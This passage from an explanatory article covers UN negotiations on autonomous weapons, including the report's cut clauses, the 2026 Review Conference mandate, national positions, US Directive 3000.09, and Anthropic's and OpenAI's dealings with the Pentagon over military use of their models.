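It is not publicly known who asked for the last deletion. Human Rights Watch accuses Russia and the United States, among others, of weakening widely supported provisions, but does not attribute this cut to either. Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name the delegations. Much of the final bargaining took place in informal consultations that campaigners did not attend.

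Some of the substance probably survived. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey listed paragraph 32 among the provisions that used the word "must" a few hours before adoption. A week later, the chair told the preparatory meeting that the measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. The speaker from Utrecht had argued on 2 September that the ability to anticipate effects essentially means predictability, so the idea would remain even if the clause fell. That is largely right for predictability but less so for traceability, which the same speaker found the least represented elsewhere in the draft and proposed to cover with a duty to keep operational logs. Investigators cannot replay a learned weapon's error without a recording of what its seeker received.

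Other provisions that were dropped late matter at least as much for trained networks. France told the preparatory meeting that the report lacked provisions on legal reviews of modified weapons, on how far a system may alter its own mission parameters, and on the technical characteristics of tests. The United States also said that the group had needed more time to agree when and how states should review modifications. An army that retrains its seekers every few months therefore gets little guidance from the text on when its original legal approval lapses.

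The chair had also removed a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Germany, Brazil and others regretted the removal.

The report defines its subject as systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention in those tasks. The chair put on record that this includes a weapon that picks individual objects itself after people give it only a class of targets. Harpy, which attacks radars of listed types, would fit that description. A "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation of vehicles. A missile that people send against such a formation may fall outside the definition,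 even if a trained network guides it.

None of this creates new law. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that each "must" in the report only restates duties a state already has, and that the report does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

### Two more years

The report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. After five days, the member states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop" instead.

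States agreed to more than they had at the previous conference in 2021, when they agreed only to consider proposals over ten days of meetings. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations that year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026, and they have not yet agreed to start negotiating it.

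The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a binding instrument that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricts all others. Even if existing law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can anticipate, a ban on unpredictable weapons could add to it by covering development as well as use, and by setting a common written standard instead of leaving each state to apply its own. To write that standard, states would have to agree on how unpredictable a weapon must be to be banned, and the discussion of paragraph 39(c) ran into trouble on that question.

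One of the restrictions that the Red Cross proposed in August would avoid part of that difficulty by limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but a network that recognises buses cannot tell from the bus's shape whether soldiers are aboard. It is more likely to judge a tank's status correctly, because a tank's shape is good evidence of its purpose. Like any list of permitted targets, though, the restriction would do nothing to prevent misidentification.

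Russia sees no convincing reason for further restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Armies would then remain free to choose their own safeguards, but outsiders could not check whether a particular weapon was predictable enough.

The American position is more detailed. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, published by a disarmament campaign group. By September it had accepted a text that refers to both control and human judgement, and praised those paragraphs as critical advances. It also asked for more sessions each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. RTS reports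 that the United States joined Russia in opposing a binding agreement in November. The US case for detailed technical work is sound, since nobody could apply a rule on predictability without it, but voluntary exchanges would reveal only what each military chose to disclose.

Campaigners think the time for discussion has passed. Stop Killer Robots wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and called the new mandate "watered-down". Before the conference, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 treaty members, about 55 per cent of the membership. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Neither majority is enough to start negotiations under the treaty, which requires consensus.

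States could instead negotiate a treaty outside the existing forum, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch raised this option in 2021. Such a treaty would not bind the military powers that stayed out. South Korea and South Africa warned in September against dividing the work among several forums because doing so might lose the states whose weapons matter most. Supporters of a separate treaty can answer that those states have had more than ten years to agree to something binding in the existing forum.

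### Directive 3000.09

National policy can go further than what diplomats have agreed. The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise that judgement without approving each strike, for example by choosing the area, time and type of target and then letting the weapon select the individual vehicle.

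The directive requires developers to verify and validate the hardware and software, and to test the whole weapon in realistic conditions. They must show that it works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Designers must reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. When developers later change the software, testers must check that the changes have not weakened the weapon's safety features.

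Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some categories, such as systems that defend a base or ship under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

The 2023 version also requires weapons with artificial intelligence to follow the department's ethical principles, which include being "traceable" and "reliable". American policy therefore already included two of the terms missing from the UN report. This is consistent with the US position in Geneva, because a government can set itself a standard without accepting it as a legal duty that others may enforce.

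The directive's weakness is that the department both interprets and enforces it. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and "realistic" tests of a learned seeker can still omit the conditions in which the seeker fails. The department can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though the defence authorisation act for the 2024 financial year requires it to tell the defence committees about changes. Cuts to the department's independent testing office leave fewer people outside the armed services to check whether a test was realistic.

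### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who may decide that a system is too unreliable for a weapon. Varella recounts that Anthropic's terms prohibited using its language model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon pressed the company to change these terms. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused, saying that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the necessary oversight does not yet exist.

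The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement and was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran while they prepared to phase it out.

Parnell addressed who should set the limits, but not whether Amodei was right about reliability. The Pentagon has a serious argument on the first point. A contractor that can veto lawful uses has some control over military policy without having been elected, and a commander needs to know that her software will remain available. But restricting the software to lawful uses settles little, because the lawfulness of an attack depends on whether the attacker can anticipate its effects. If the model is as unreliable as Amodei claimed, some of the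 uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open might not be lawful.

Amodei's claim deserves weight because companies seldom call their own product unfit for a large customer's purposes, though Anthropic also presents itself as a cautious developer and benefits from that reputation. The claim concerns general-purpose models such as Claude, so it is not evidence about a small recognition network that a missile maker has trained and tested for one type of target. Engineers would have to test a seeker that uses such a network on its own task. The remarks Varella quotes also contain no error rates.

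Hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The reported contract bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The strength of this restriction depends on what those rules require. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that this is different from requiring human control. On that reading, the clause would allow OpenAI's system to direct an autonomous weapon independently unless another rule required human control.
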